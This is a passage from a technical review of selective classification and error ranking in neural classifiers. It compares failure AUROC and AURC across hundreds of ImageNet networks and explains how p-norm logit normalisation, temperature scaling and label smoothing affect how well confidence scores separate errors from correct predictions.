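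Khallaf and Sharoff's results give some idea of how closely TI agrees with other measures on the same classifier. Across five languages, TI's Kendall rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.23 and 0.55 with the area under the risk-coverage curve, and between 0.16 and 0.44 with failure AUROC. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since a fifth of the data for one language is only about 200 to 350 sentences. They chose failure AUROC as their primary measure. They also computed TI at a fixed coverage of 95%, because they consider it impractical to abstain on a large share of inputs, as a weak classifier must do to reach TI's optimal point. Their model had a macro-F1 of about 0.68 on encyclopedia text unlike its training data, so it would have to reject nearly a third of the sentences.

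Other proposals since TI do not rely on a single coverage. Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, define trustworthiness by how well a model supports decisions that maximise a user's benefit. They argue that the better calibrated of two models can be the less trustworthy, and prove that a correct ranking is sufficient for trustworthiness under their definition. They recommend AUC, the general ranking measure on which failure AUROC is based. *Trust, or Don't Predict* (2025) rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, and summarises the results as an area.

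*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) fixes the required accuracy instead of the coverage. If the requirement is 95%, the system accepts only predictions with a stated probability of at least 0.95, and these must be at least 95% accurate for each predicted class and for each true class. Among classifiers that meet this condition, the best one rejects the fewest inputs. Because the threshold applies to the stated probability, a classifier with a perfect ranking but badly calibrated confidence can fail even with a TI of 1.

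## What comparisons of hundreds of trained classifiers show

Ao and colleagues computed their Trust Index for eleven networks, too few to show how often the more accurate of two classifiers is worse at ranking its errors. Galil and colleagues tested 523 networks and found almost no overall relation between accuracy and ranking quality. Cattelan and Silva then tested 84 networks and traced most of the bad rankings to the confidence score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Replacing the MSP with another function of the same logits removed most of the differences in ranking quality between networks of similar accuracy.

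### 523 ImageNet classifiers

Galil and colleagues took their networks from Torchvision and timm, two public libraries of trained image classifiers. The collection therefore reflects what a developer could download at the time, and it includes many designs, sizes and training methods. In their main comparison, they used the MSP as the confidence score and measured failure AUROC, expected calibration error (ECE) and the largest coverage at a required accuracy.

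The median failure AUROC was 85%. Across all 523 networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and failure AUROC was 0.03, so a network's accuracy gave almost no information about how well its MSP separated errors from correct predictions. This correlation describes only this collection, which contains dozens of variants of some designs and only a few of others.

Galil and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout on 11 of the networks, with 30 runs per image and the entropy of the average prediction as the measure of uncertainty. Failure AUROC fell for all 11, by between 0.7 and 2.3 points. Some of that loss probably comes from using entropy instead of the MSP. For VGG16, failure AUROC fell from 86.6% to 85.0%. Cattelan and Silva measured 85.6% for the same network using the entropy of a single ordinary run, so the switch to entropy accounts for about one point of the drop.

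### The case of EfficientNet-V2-XL

EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest failure AUROC of the 523 networks, and ViT-L/16-384, a large vision transformer, had the highest. Galil and colleagues compared both with ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller and much less accurate transformer. Cattelan and Silva tested the same three networks, and the figures below are theirs, except for the AURC of ViT-B/32-SAM, which is calculated from its normalised AURC.

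| Network, with the MSP | Accuracy | AURC | Normalised AURC | Largest coverage at 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.070 | 0.440 | none |
| ViT-B/32-SAM | 73.7% | 0.076 | 0.169 | 36.2% |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 0.026 | 0.147 | 61.9% |

EfficientNet-V2-XL makes 12 fewer errors per hundred images than ViT-B/32-SAM when both classify every image. But EfficientNet-V2-XL's selective risk never falls below 5%, and at low coverage it rises as the threshold goes up, because errors are more common among the model's most confident predictions than among slightly less confident ones. A user with a 2% error limit could accept ViT-B/32-SAM's predictions on more than a third of the images, but none of EfficientNet-V2-XL's.

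A network can also combine high accuracy with good ranking. ViT-L/16-384 is better than the other two networks in every column.

### Accuracy and ranking within families

The overall correlation is 0.03, but there are larger correlations within families of networks that share a design. Galil and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between accuracy and failure AUROC for each family. A positive value means that the more accurate members tend to have confidence scores that better separate errors from correct predictions.

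| Family | Networks | Correlation between accuracy and failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.03 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT, not distilled | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 15 | −0.70 |

A developer who replaces a ViT with a more accurate one can therefore expect a better ranking too, but replacing an EfficientNet-V2 with a more accurate one will probably make the ranking worse. The correlation between the number of parameters and failure AUROC also varied. It was −0.79 among XCiTs trained without distillation and +0.35 among distilled XCiTs.

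Correlations are strong within only some families, although Galil and colleagues describe the within-family correlations as strong. Of the 15 families with at least ten networks, six have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The largest family, EfficientNet, has almost no correlation. Several of the most extreme values come from very small families. With only four networks, a perfect positive or negative correlation occurs by chance one time in twelve.

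The ViT row also excludes 26 vision transformers trained in other ways, which Galil and colleagues list separately because their confidence scores were less impressive. The correlation among those 26 was 0.23. The differences between families are therefore partly due to training methods, and a family's correlation may not hold for a new member trained differently.

### Distillation and the best vision transformers

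Galil and colleagues compared training methods using pairs of networks that had the same design and differed in only one part of their training. Knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network, almost always raised failure AUROC. Its median gain was larger than that of adversarial training, pretraining on a larger dataset or training with partly labelled data. Distillation also improved ECE the most.

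Student networks' confidence scores often separated errors from correct predictions better than their teachers' scores did, so copying the teacher's ranking can't fully explain the result. In one set of experiments, developers removed parts of a network and then used distillation, training the smaller network to imitate the original. The smaller networks had better confidence scores than the originals. Removing parts without distillation did not improve the scores, which suggests that distillation caused the improvement. Galil and colleagues could not explain why distillation helps.

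In the matched pairs, pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, slightly improved ECE but tended to lower failure AUROC. In eight pairs of vision transformers from one research group, it raised failure AUROC, but by only 0.16 points.

The best networks were a group of vision transformers. One of them reached 99% accuracy on accepted predictions at 47% coverage, and no network outside the group exceeded 30% coverage at that accuracy. Eighteen of the transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, including two with only 22 million and 36 million parameters, also had a higher failure AUROC than Plex L, which scored 87.7%. Plex L is a large transformer that its developers pretrained on four billion images specifically to produce good uncertainty estimates.

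Design alone does not explain these results, because other vision transformers with very similar designs were much worse at ranking their errors. Galil and colleagues compared the training settings and found that pretraining, the choice of optimiser and elaborate changes to the training images were not enough to explain the difference. Only the number of images the network processed before each update separated the two groups. It was 4,096 for every successful method and at most 2,048 for the others. The researchers doubted that a factor of two could explain such a large difference.

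### A repair that uses only the logits

All these results depend on the MSP. A network can have a bad MSP ranking even though its logits contain the information needed for a better one, and Cattelan and Silva set out to find how often this happens. They compared more than 20 confidence scores that a developer can compute from the logits of a finished network. The best, which they call MaxLogit-pNorm, takes four steps:

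1. Centre the logits by subtracting their mean $\mu$ from each of them.
2. Divide the centred logits by their $p$-norm, a measure of their overall size.
3. Take the largest result as the confidence score.
4. Choose $p$ by trying several values on labelled images that the network did not see in training, and keep the value with the lowest AURC.

For logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, the score is

$$g_p(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{C} |z_j - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

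The photograph with logits 4 for cat, 2 for fox and 1 for dog has a mean logit of 2.33 and centred logits of 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. With $p = 2$, the norm is 2.16 and the score is 1.67/2.16 = 0.77. With $p = 5$, the norm is 1.76 and the score is 0.94. A larger $p$ gives the biggest centred logits more influence on the norm and leaves the small ones with almost none.

Dividing by the norm removes the effect of scale. If all three logits double to 8, 4 and 2, the MSP rises from 0.84 to 0.98, but the new score stays the same because it depends only on how large the logits are relative to one another.

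The search for $p$ is short because Cattelan and Silva found that trying the whole numbers from 0 to 10 was enough. If no value beats the MSP, the developer keeps the MSP. The network's weights and predicted classes don't change, so its accuracy stays the same and any improvement in AURC comes from the ranking.

Centring made little difference for most networks, whose logits already averaged close to zero, but it clearly helped the few whose logits did not. It also lets developers use the method on a network that returns only probabilities, because the logarithm of each probability equals the original logit minus a constant, which centring removes.

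### Results on 84 networks

Cattelan and Silva evaluated every ImageNet classifier then available in Torchvision and several from timm that Galil and colleagues had highlighted. They randomly split the 50,000 validation images into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and ran the evaluation on ten such splits.

The table gives the normalised AURC of seven networks (lower is better). The two middle columns show results with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number called the temperature. The usual method is to choose the temperature that maximises the likelihood, the probability that the network gives to the true classes of the tuning images. Cattelan and Silva used this method and also chose the temperature by minimising AURC.

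| Network | Accuracy | MSP | Temperature chosen by likelihood | Temperature chosen by AURC | $p$-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.202 |
| ViT-B/32-SAM | 73.7% | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 0.191 | 0.192 | 0.191 | 0.198 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 81.6% | 0.359 | 0.229 | 0.186 | 0.167 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.1% | 0.301 | 0.232 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
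| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 | 0.169 |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.151 |

EfficientNet-V2-XL improved from 0.440 to 0.169, a reduction of about 62%. Its failure AUROC rose from 77.3% to 87.4%, and its AURC fell from 0.070 to 0.034. It could not reach a 2% error at any coverage with the MSP, but it did so at 55.3% coverage with the $p$-norm score, compared with 36.2% for ViT-B/32-SAM.

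Normalised AURC improved by more than 0.01 for 58 of the 84 networks. For the other 26, no alternative was noticeably better than the MSP, and some were worse. VGG16's normalised AURC would have worsened from 0.184 to 0.202 with the $p$-norm score, so a developer should check the result on labelled images before replacing the MSP.

Without the normalisation, the largest logit is a very poor score, and EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalised AURC rises to 0.768. The gap between the two largest logits is much simpler, with nothing to tune, yet it does surprisingly well and lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalised AURC to 0.194. Averaged over the 84 networks, with losses and gains below 0.01 counted as zero, the gap improved normalised AURC by 0.055, and the tuned $p$-norm score improved it by 0.069. Temperature scaling improved it by 0.037 when the temperature was tuned for likelihood and by 0.058 when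 it was tuned for AURC.

The $p$-norm score needs few labelled images for tuning. With 500 images instead of 5,000, its average improvement was still 0.067, while the improvement from temperature scaling tuned for AURC dropped from 0.058 to 0.052. Cattelan and Silva conclude that fewer than 500 images, or less than one for every two classes, are enough for nearly the full benefit on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 100 were enough.

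Fixing $p$ at 5 for all networks gave an average improvement of 0.068, almost the same as tuning $p$ for each one, whereas fixing it at 2 gave only 0.015. These averages assume that a developer keeps the MSP for any network where it works better. The labelled images are therefore mainly useful for deciding whether to replace the MSP.

Results were similar on two other datasets. The $p$-norm score gave the best results for a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-100, and it considerably improved results for an EfficientNet-V2-XL that Cattelan and Silva had adapted to recognise cat and dog breeds. The benefit is therefore not limited to ImageNet, but one network per dataset is too few to show how common it is elsewhere.

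### What the repair refutes

The repair reverses the conclusion of the main case. After it, EfficientNet-V2-XL has less than half the AURC of ViT-B/32-SAM and higher coverage at a 2% error, as well as being more accurate. Its logits already contained a good ranking before the repair. A developer who chose ViT-B/32-SAM for its better error detection would have given up 12 points of accuracy, when the repair could have improved EfficientNet-V2-XL's error detection using a few hundred labelled images.

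The same reversal occurs between two versions of MNASNet, a small network for mobile phones. The larger version, MNASNet-1.3, is 76.5% accurate, compared with 73.5% for MNASNet-1.0. But with the MSP, the larger version has a worse AURC, 0.097 compared with 0.080. The repair lowers its AURC to 0.068, while MNASNet-1.0 still uses the MSP and stays at 0.080.

After the repair, accuracy almost completely determines the order of the 84 networks by AURC, and Cattelan and Silva report a rank correlation extremely close to 1 in absolute value. This is evidence that the networks have become similar in ranking quality, but it is limited because AURC itself depends on accuracy. The correlation would also be perfect if all 84 networks ranked their predictions at random.

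Normalised AURC is a better test, and it supports the main claim. Among networks with accuracies between 80% and 86%, it ranged from 0.157 to 0.440 with the MSP and from about 0.155 to 0.172 after the repair. Much less accurate networks still ranked their errors less well. For example, AlexNet, with an accuracy of 56.5%, stayed at 0.223. More accurate networks therefore tend to be better at detecting their own errors once each has a suitable score.

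Some small reversals remain. DenseNet121 is 0.7 points more accurate than ViT-B/32-SAM, but its AURC is slightly worse (0.078 against 0.076), and the MSP is the best choice for both networks. Within EfficientNet-V2, the smallest and least accurate of the four versions tested still has the best normalised AURC after the repair, though the range across the four shrank from 0.231–0.440 to 0.158–0.169. So the negative relation that Galil and colleagues reported can persist within a family even when the differences are too small to matter to most users.

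The repair doesn't help a developer who downloads a network and simply sets a threshold on its MSP. EfficientNet-V2-XL still can't reach 95% accuracy when used this way, and its headline accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Cattelan and Silva argue that researchers should compare networks only after simple tuning of this kind. That is the right comparison for developers who will do the tuning, but anyone who skips it will get the performance shown in the original MSP figures.

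The repair also does not settle the findings about distillation, since the 84 networks include none of the distilled families that Galil and colleagues tested. Distillation's advantage might disappear after the repair if distillation mainly corrects the same faults as the $p$-norm score, but it should remain if distillation gives the network better information about which images are hard. Testing the matched pairs with both scores would distinguish the two explanations.

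Both studies used designs published by 2022, so the share of networks that gained, 58 of 84, could be higher or lower for later networks and training methods. Checking a newer network takes only its logits and a few hundred labelled images.

### Whether temperature scaling changes the ranking

Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling greatly improved failure AUROC for most of their networks, but Rabanser and Papernot found that it left ranking errors almost unchanged. The two results look contradictory, partly because people often assume that dividing every logit by the same number cannot change which predictions are most confident.

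With two classes, that assumption is correct. If $\hat{y}$ is the chosen class, the MSP at temperature $T$ is

$$\text{MSP}_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \hat{y}} e^{-(z_{\hat{y}} - z_j)/T}}$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term, which depends on the gap between the two logits. The input with the larger gap scores higher at every temperature, so the ranking of inputs never changes. With three or more classes, the sum has a term for each class other than the predicted one, and the temperature affects how much each term counts.

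| Logits | MSP at temperature 1 | MSP at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5, −10) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| (2, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The first input has one close rival, and the second has two that are further away. At temperature 1, the two distant rivals together add 0.67 to the sum and the close one adds 0.61, so the first input has the higher confidence. At temperature 0.5, the distant rivals together add 0.22 and the close one adds 0.37, so the second input has the higher confidence.

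As the temperature approaches zero, only the runner-up class matters, and the ranking becomes the same as ranking by the gap between the two largest logits. That gap, a low temperature and the $p$-norm score tend to help the same networks because all three reduce the influence of unlikely classes, and ImageNet has hundreds of those for every picture. Cattelan and Silva measured this influence in EfficientNet-B3. With the ordinary MSP, the classes ranked hundredth and lower together had twice the weight of the runner-up. A tuned temperature reduced their combined weight to 0.5% of the runner-up's, and the $p$-norm score reduced it to 2.4%.

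It also fits the results of Galil and colleagues, where failure AUROC tended to rise in networks that received a temperature below 1 and fall in those that received a temperature above 1. A temperature above 1 gives unlikely classes more weight.

Rabanser and Papernot accept that temperature scaling can reorder inputs when there are more than two classes, but they argue that it does so only for a "vanishingly small subset" of them, because two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures, where their scores are equal. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two inputs stay in their new order beyond the crossing. The two inputs in the table cross at a temperature of about 0.87, and the second has the higher score at every temperature below that. The amount of reordering therefore depends on how many pairs cross between 1 and the chosen temperature.

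For some networks, adjusting the temperature changes the order of many predictions. When Cattelan and Silva chose EfficientNet-V2-XL's temperature by AURC, its failure AUROC rose from 77.3% to 86.1%. This means that at least 8.8% of all pairs of one right and one wrong prediction changed order.

The experiments by Rabanser and Papernot are still consistent with this, because they used different networks. They trained their three CIFAR-100 networks with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and applied the usual temperature scaling for calibration. Several of the 84 ImageNet networks behaved the same way. VGG16, DenseNet121 and ViT-L/16-384 gained almost nothing from any temperature, because the MSP was already about as good as the alternatives.

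However, ordinary training does not guarantee this result. The VGG19 that Cattelan and Silva trained on CIFAR-100 also used the cross-entropy loss, and it did benefit from the $p$-norm score, so the effect of a new score has to be measured on each network.

The benefit of temperature scaling also depends on the metric used to choose the temperature. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the temperature with the highest likelihood reduced normalised AURC from 0.440 to 0.351, while the temperature with the lowest AURC reduced it to 0.196. Galil and colleagues used likelihood, which helps explain why the weak networks in their study improved but did not catch up with the best vision transformers.

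Temperature scaling can therefore improve ranking substantially when a problem has many classes, the MSP gives too much weight to unlikely classes, and the developer tunes the temperature for ranking. Outside those conditions, a developer should expect the small effects that Rabanser and Papernot found. They also make the broader point that better rejection requires a score that reorders predictions. This applies to the $p$-norm score too, which in effect gives each input its own temperature.

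Tuning the temperature for ranking usually gives worse calibration than tuning it for likelihood. In Cattelan and Silva's tests, the average ECE was 13.1% with the original MSP, 3.0% with the temperature chosen by likelihood and 10.4% with the temperature chosen by AURC. A system that needs both good ranking and good calibration can compute two numbers from the same logits, one to decide whether to accept the prediction and another to report as the probability that the prediction is right.

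## Why accurate classifiers can misrank their own errors

The repair by Cattelan and Silva leaves open why a network as accurate as EfficientNet-V2-XL ranks its predictions so badly by the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The best-supported explanation is label smoothing, a common training technique that often raises accuracy but makes confident errors harder to find. A new confidence score cannot remove the part of the shortfall in error detection that comes from the data or the limits of the model.

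### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap $\Delta(c)$ between a classifier's accuracy at coverage $c$ and that of a perfect ranking. For the gap measured on a test set, $\widehat{\Delta}(c)$, the bound has five terms:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(c) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}(c) + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}}(c) + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}(c)$$

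The first three depend on two true probabilities for each input $x$. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the most likely class and $q(x)$ the probability of the class that the classifier chose. They are equal if the classifier chose the most likely class; otherwise $q(x)$ is lower. Let $A_c$ be the inputs that the system accepts at coverage $c$, and $A_c^{*}$ the inputs that it would accept if it ranked them by $q(x)$. Then

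$$\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\,1 - m(x) \mid x \in A_c\,]$$

$$\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\,m(x) - q(x) \mid x \in A_c\,]$$

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\,q(x) \mid x \in A_c^{*}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q(x) \mid x \in A_c\,]$$

The Bayes term measures label noise, the approximation term measures the extra error from not always choosing the most likely class, and the ranking term measures the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs.

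The formula for the approximation term above corrects the published one. For two classes, Rabanser and Papernot use the average difference between $q(x)$ and the probability of class 1. That difference is zero whenever the classifier answers "class 1", even if class 1 is unlikely. Suppose every input has a 10% chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier always chooses class 1. The three published terms add up to 0.1, but the gap they are meant to bound is 0.9 at 10% coverage. The bound holds with the corrected formula, which measures the distance from the best possible classifier, as their verbal description says.

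An example shows how the terms behave. Inputs fall into four equally common groups:

| Group | Probability of the most likely class | Probability of the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The classifier's accuracy is 77.5%. At 50% coverage, the best choice is to accept groups 1 and 2, where 95% of the answers are right. If the classifier is instead most confident on groups 1 and 4, only 70% of the accepted answers are right. A perfect ranking would make no errors at this coverage, so the gap is 30 points. The ranking term is 25 points, the Bayes term is 20 and the approximation term is 10, for a total of 55.

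The total is too high because the Bayes and approximation terms already add up to the whole error rate on the accepted inputs, and the ranking term then counts part of it again. If the Bayes and approximation terms are calculated on groups 1 and 2 instead, they come to 5 and 0 points, and the three terms add up to exactly 30. The same change makes the sum exact at any coverage up to the classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot's bound, which they call an "error budget", limits the size of the gap but doesn't divide it into shares. They warn that the sources interact, since a larger network can reduce both the approximation term and the ranking term.

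The last two terms cover practical problems. The sampling term is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} = C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test examples, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and $C$ is a constant. Four times as many examples halve it. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$, includes training that stops short of the lowest possible loss and differences between the training data and the data in use. It also includes smaller effects, such as choosing the threshold on a limited sample. With 1,000 validation examples and a target coverage of 80%, the actual coverage typically misses the target by about 1.3 points.

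### Experiments on each source

Rabanser and Papernot varied one source at a time and measured the area of the gap over all coverages, which is the excess AURC. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives figures for three networks on CIFAR-100. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain examples during training and adds a class for abstaining.

| Network | Measure | MSP | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Average of five networks |
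|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Excess AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 14.2% | 0.8% | 11.6% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Excess AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| WideResNet-50 | Excess AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 6.6% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging five networks reduced excess AURC by 16% to 24%, while temperature scaling changed it by at most 0.001. The larger networks had much smaller gaps than the small one, which Rabanser and Papernot attribute to lower approximation error.

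However, a larger network or an average of five networks usually makes fewer errors, and that alone can reduce excess AURC. In another experiment, Rabanser and Papernot also reported accuracy, which shows how much this matters. They compared two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's language model, on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects). The confidence score was the highest probability for the first word fragment of the answer. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

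| Model | Test | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model's excess AURC is more than 20% lower on both tests, but its normalised AURC is no better. The larger model makes fewer errors, and its confidence separates them from correct answers about as well as the smaller model's does. Its lower excess AURC is therefore not evidence that larger models rank their errors better.

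To study label noise, Rabanser and Papernot first used two artificial crescents of points that overlap more as the noise increases. More overlap lowered accuracy at a given coverage. They then split the MMLU questions into quarters by how well people and language models agreed on the answers. The smaller Gemma model had an excess AURC of 0.018 on the quarter with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. Random confidence scores have an expected excess AURC of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so rejection helped little on the quarter with the least agreement. But some of those questions may have clear answers that are hard for language models, so the result may reflect the model's limits as well as noise.

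To test for ranking error, Rabanser and Papernot held out a fifth of the training images and used them to train a small second network to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, the second network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence hardly grew during training. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars (photographs of 196 car models), the advantage grew considerably when the confidence score was the MSP, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near zero when the score came from averaging five networks' predictions. The single networks' features therefore appear to contain information about errors that the MSP omits. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because they measured it by squared error, which also falls when calibration improves.

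### What label smoothing does

Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing moves a small share $\alpha$ of the target from the right class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. If $y$ is the right class, the target for class $k$ is

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k = y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Developers use label smoothing to reduce overfitting. With a smoothing parameter of $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, it sets the training target to 0.9001 for the right class and 0.0001 for each of the others. Xia and colleagues note that label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers don't mention it.

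Label smoothing would not change the ranking if a network fitted the smoothed targets perfectly. The network would give class $k$ a probability of $(1-\alpha)P(k \mid x) + \alpha/K$, where $P(k \mid x)$ is the true probability, $\alpha$ is the amount of smoothing and $K$ is the number of classes. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a large $K$, a true probability of 0.95 would become about 0.86 and one of 0.4 would become about 0.36, preserving their order. Xia and colleagues argue that label smoothing harms the ranking because real networks fit some inputs better than others.

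Their explanation starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit. Training lowers a logit if its gradient is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative. Let $p_k$ be the network's output for class $k$. Averaged over the possible labels of input $x$, the gradients are

$$\text{ordinary training:} \quad p_k - P(k \mid x)$$

$$\text{label smoothing:} \quad p_k - (1-\alpha)P(k \mid x) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

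Subtracting the first from the second gives the effect of label smoothing:

$$\alpha\left(P(k \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The top logit belongs to the class that the network chose, whose true probability is one minus the probability of error, $P_{\text{error}}$. Label smoothing therefore adds a downward push on the top logit of

$$\alpha\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, label smoothing's downward push on the top logit is about 0.095 for an input with a 5% chance of error and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. Suppose the network has fitted the second input badly and so is equally confident about both. The stronger push on the first input then tends to leave the second, whose prediction is probably wrong, with the higher confidence.

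The push is also uneven for single training examples, where the label is known. Label smoothing adds a downward push of 0.0999 when the network's answer is right and an upward push of 0.0001 when it is wrong.

This argument compares the two losses at one moment in training, so it doesn't establish where training will end. Xia and colleagues therefore looked for traces of the uneven push in finished networks. They compared right and wrong predictions with the same MSP on held-out images. After label smoothing, the wrong predictions had higher top logits on average, whereas after ordinary training, right and wrong predictions had similar top logits. The uneven push would produce this difference, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the push harms the MSP ranking.

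### Training runs that change only label smoothing

Xia and colleagues measured the harm by training networks from scratch and varying only $\alpha$. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S-16, and tested both on 40,000 images. They avoided mixup and similar techniques because those also alter the labels. On the street scenes of Cityscapes, they trained DeepLabV3+, which assigns a class to every pixel, and tested every network on the same 5,000 pixels from each of 400 images.

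Label smoothing slightly reduced selective risk at high coverage. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks became worse than the ordinary ones, especially at larger values of $\alpha$. With an error limit of 1% on ImageNet, every network trained with label smoothing had close to zero coverage, so a user would have had to reject almost every prediction, even from a network with slightly better accuracy.

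On one Cityscapes image, both DeepLabV3+ networks mistook part of a pavement for road. The smoothed network was extremely confident about those pixels, but the ordinary network was much less certain, so a threshold could have caught its error.

Xia and colleagues then tested whether the damage is greater on inputs that a network fits badly. The networks had trained only on photographs. They added 50,889 sketches of the ImageNet classes to the 40,000 photographs and accepted only the most confident 10% of predictions, which covered 9,088 pictures. The overall error rates in the table are calculated from the published counts.

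| $\alpha$ | ResNet-50 errors on photographs | ResNet-50 errors on sketches | ResNet-50 error rate | ViT-S-16 errors on photographs | ViT-S-16 errors on sketches | ViT-S-16 error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94 | 74 | 1.8% | 90 | 35 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% | 158 | 102 | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% | 196 | 161 | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% | 254 | 294 | 6.0% |

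Between ordinary training and $\alpha = 0.3$, accepted errors on photographs almost tripled for both the ResNet-50 and ViT-S-16. On sketches, they rose almost ninefold for the ResNet-50 and about eightfold for ViT-S-16. This supports the explanation based on uneven fit. Even the common setting of 0.1 nearly tripled the ResNet-50's overall error rate and doubled that of ViT-S-16.

Label smoothing also worsened AURC in smaller tests on two sets of customer records, where accuracy stayed about the same, and on film reviews, where accuracy improved. These tests are weaker evidence because they had only two classes and used $\alpha = 0.6$, far above the usual setting. On the customer records, AURC also worsened less, and the networks made so few errors that Xia and colleagues expect the curves to vary between training runs.

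A negative $\alpha$ would reverse the push, but the loss would then have no minimum. With $\alpha = -0.1$, for example, the target for the right class is about 1.1, which no softmax output can reach. Xia and colleagues could not get training to run stably with a negative $\alpha$.

### Why normalising the logits undoes the damage

Xia and colleagues applied the $p$-norm score of Cattelan and Silva to their own networks. It brought the networks trained with label smoothing close to those trained without it, and made little difference to the latter. Label smoothing harmed other softmax-based scores, such as entropy, about as much as it harmed the MSP.

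The $p$-norm score works because it uses information that softmax discards. Softmax depends on the differences between logits, so if the highest few logits all rise by the same amount, the MSP hardly changes. The $p$-norm score depends on their ratios, and it falls. Take a problem with 1,000 classes where all but two of the logits are zero:

| Two highest logits | MSP | $p$-norm score with $p = 5$ |
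|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 0.876 | 0.935 |
| 14 and 12 | 0.880 | 0.927 |

The MSP ranks the second prediction slightly above the first, while the $p$-norm score ranks it below. In a network trained with label smoothing, a higher top logit among predictions with the same MSP suggests an error, so the $p$-norm score tends to move errors down the ranking. In an ordinarily trained network, right and wrong predictions with the same MSP have similar top logits, so the score has nothing to correct.

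Xia and colleagues prove a version of this result in which all the logits are positive and rise together. The proof doesn't strictly cover the score in use, because that score subtracts the mean logit, which cancels any shift that all the logits share. In their measurements, though, the highest few logits varied far more than the rest and dominated the score. Among predictions with a similar MSP, the $p$-norm score did fall as the top logit rose.

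The correction is incomplete. On another Cityscapes image, a large misclassified area kept its high confidence after normalisation in both the ordinary network and the smoothed one.

### Mixup and other mixed labels

Mixup also softens one-hot labels. A training image that blends 70% cat and 30% fox has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for fox. Mixup lowered failure AUROC in the controlled runs by Zhu and colleagues, and CutMix worsened AURC on familiar images in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

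The gradient analysis of label smoothing doesn't directly apply to these methods because it compares two losses on the same input, whereas mixup changes both the input and the label. Xia and colleagues suggest a similar analysis of mixup as future work. There is good evidence that mixup can harm ranking, but not yet an equally detailed explanation of how.

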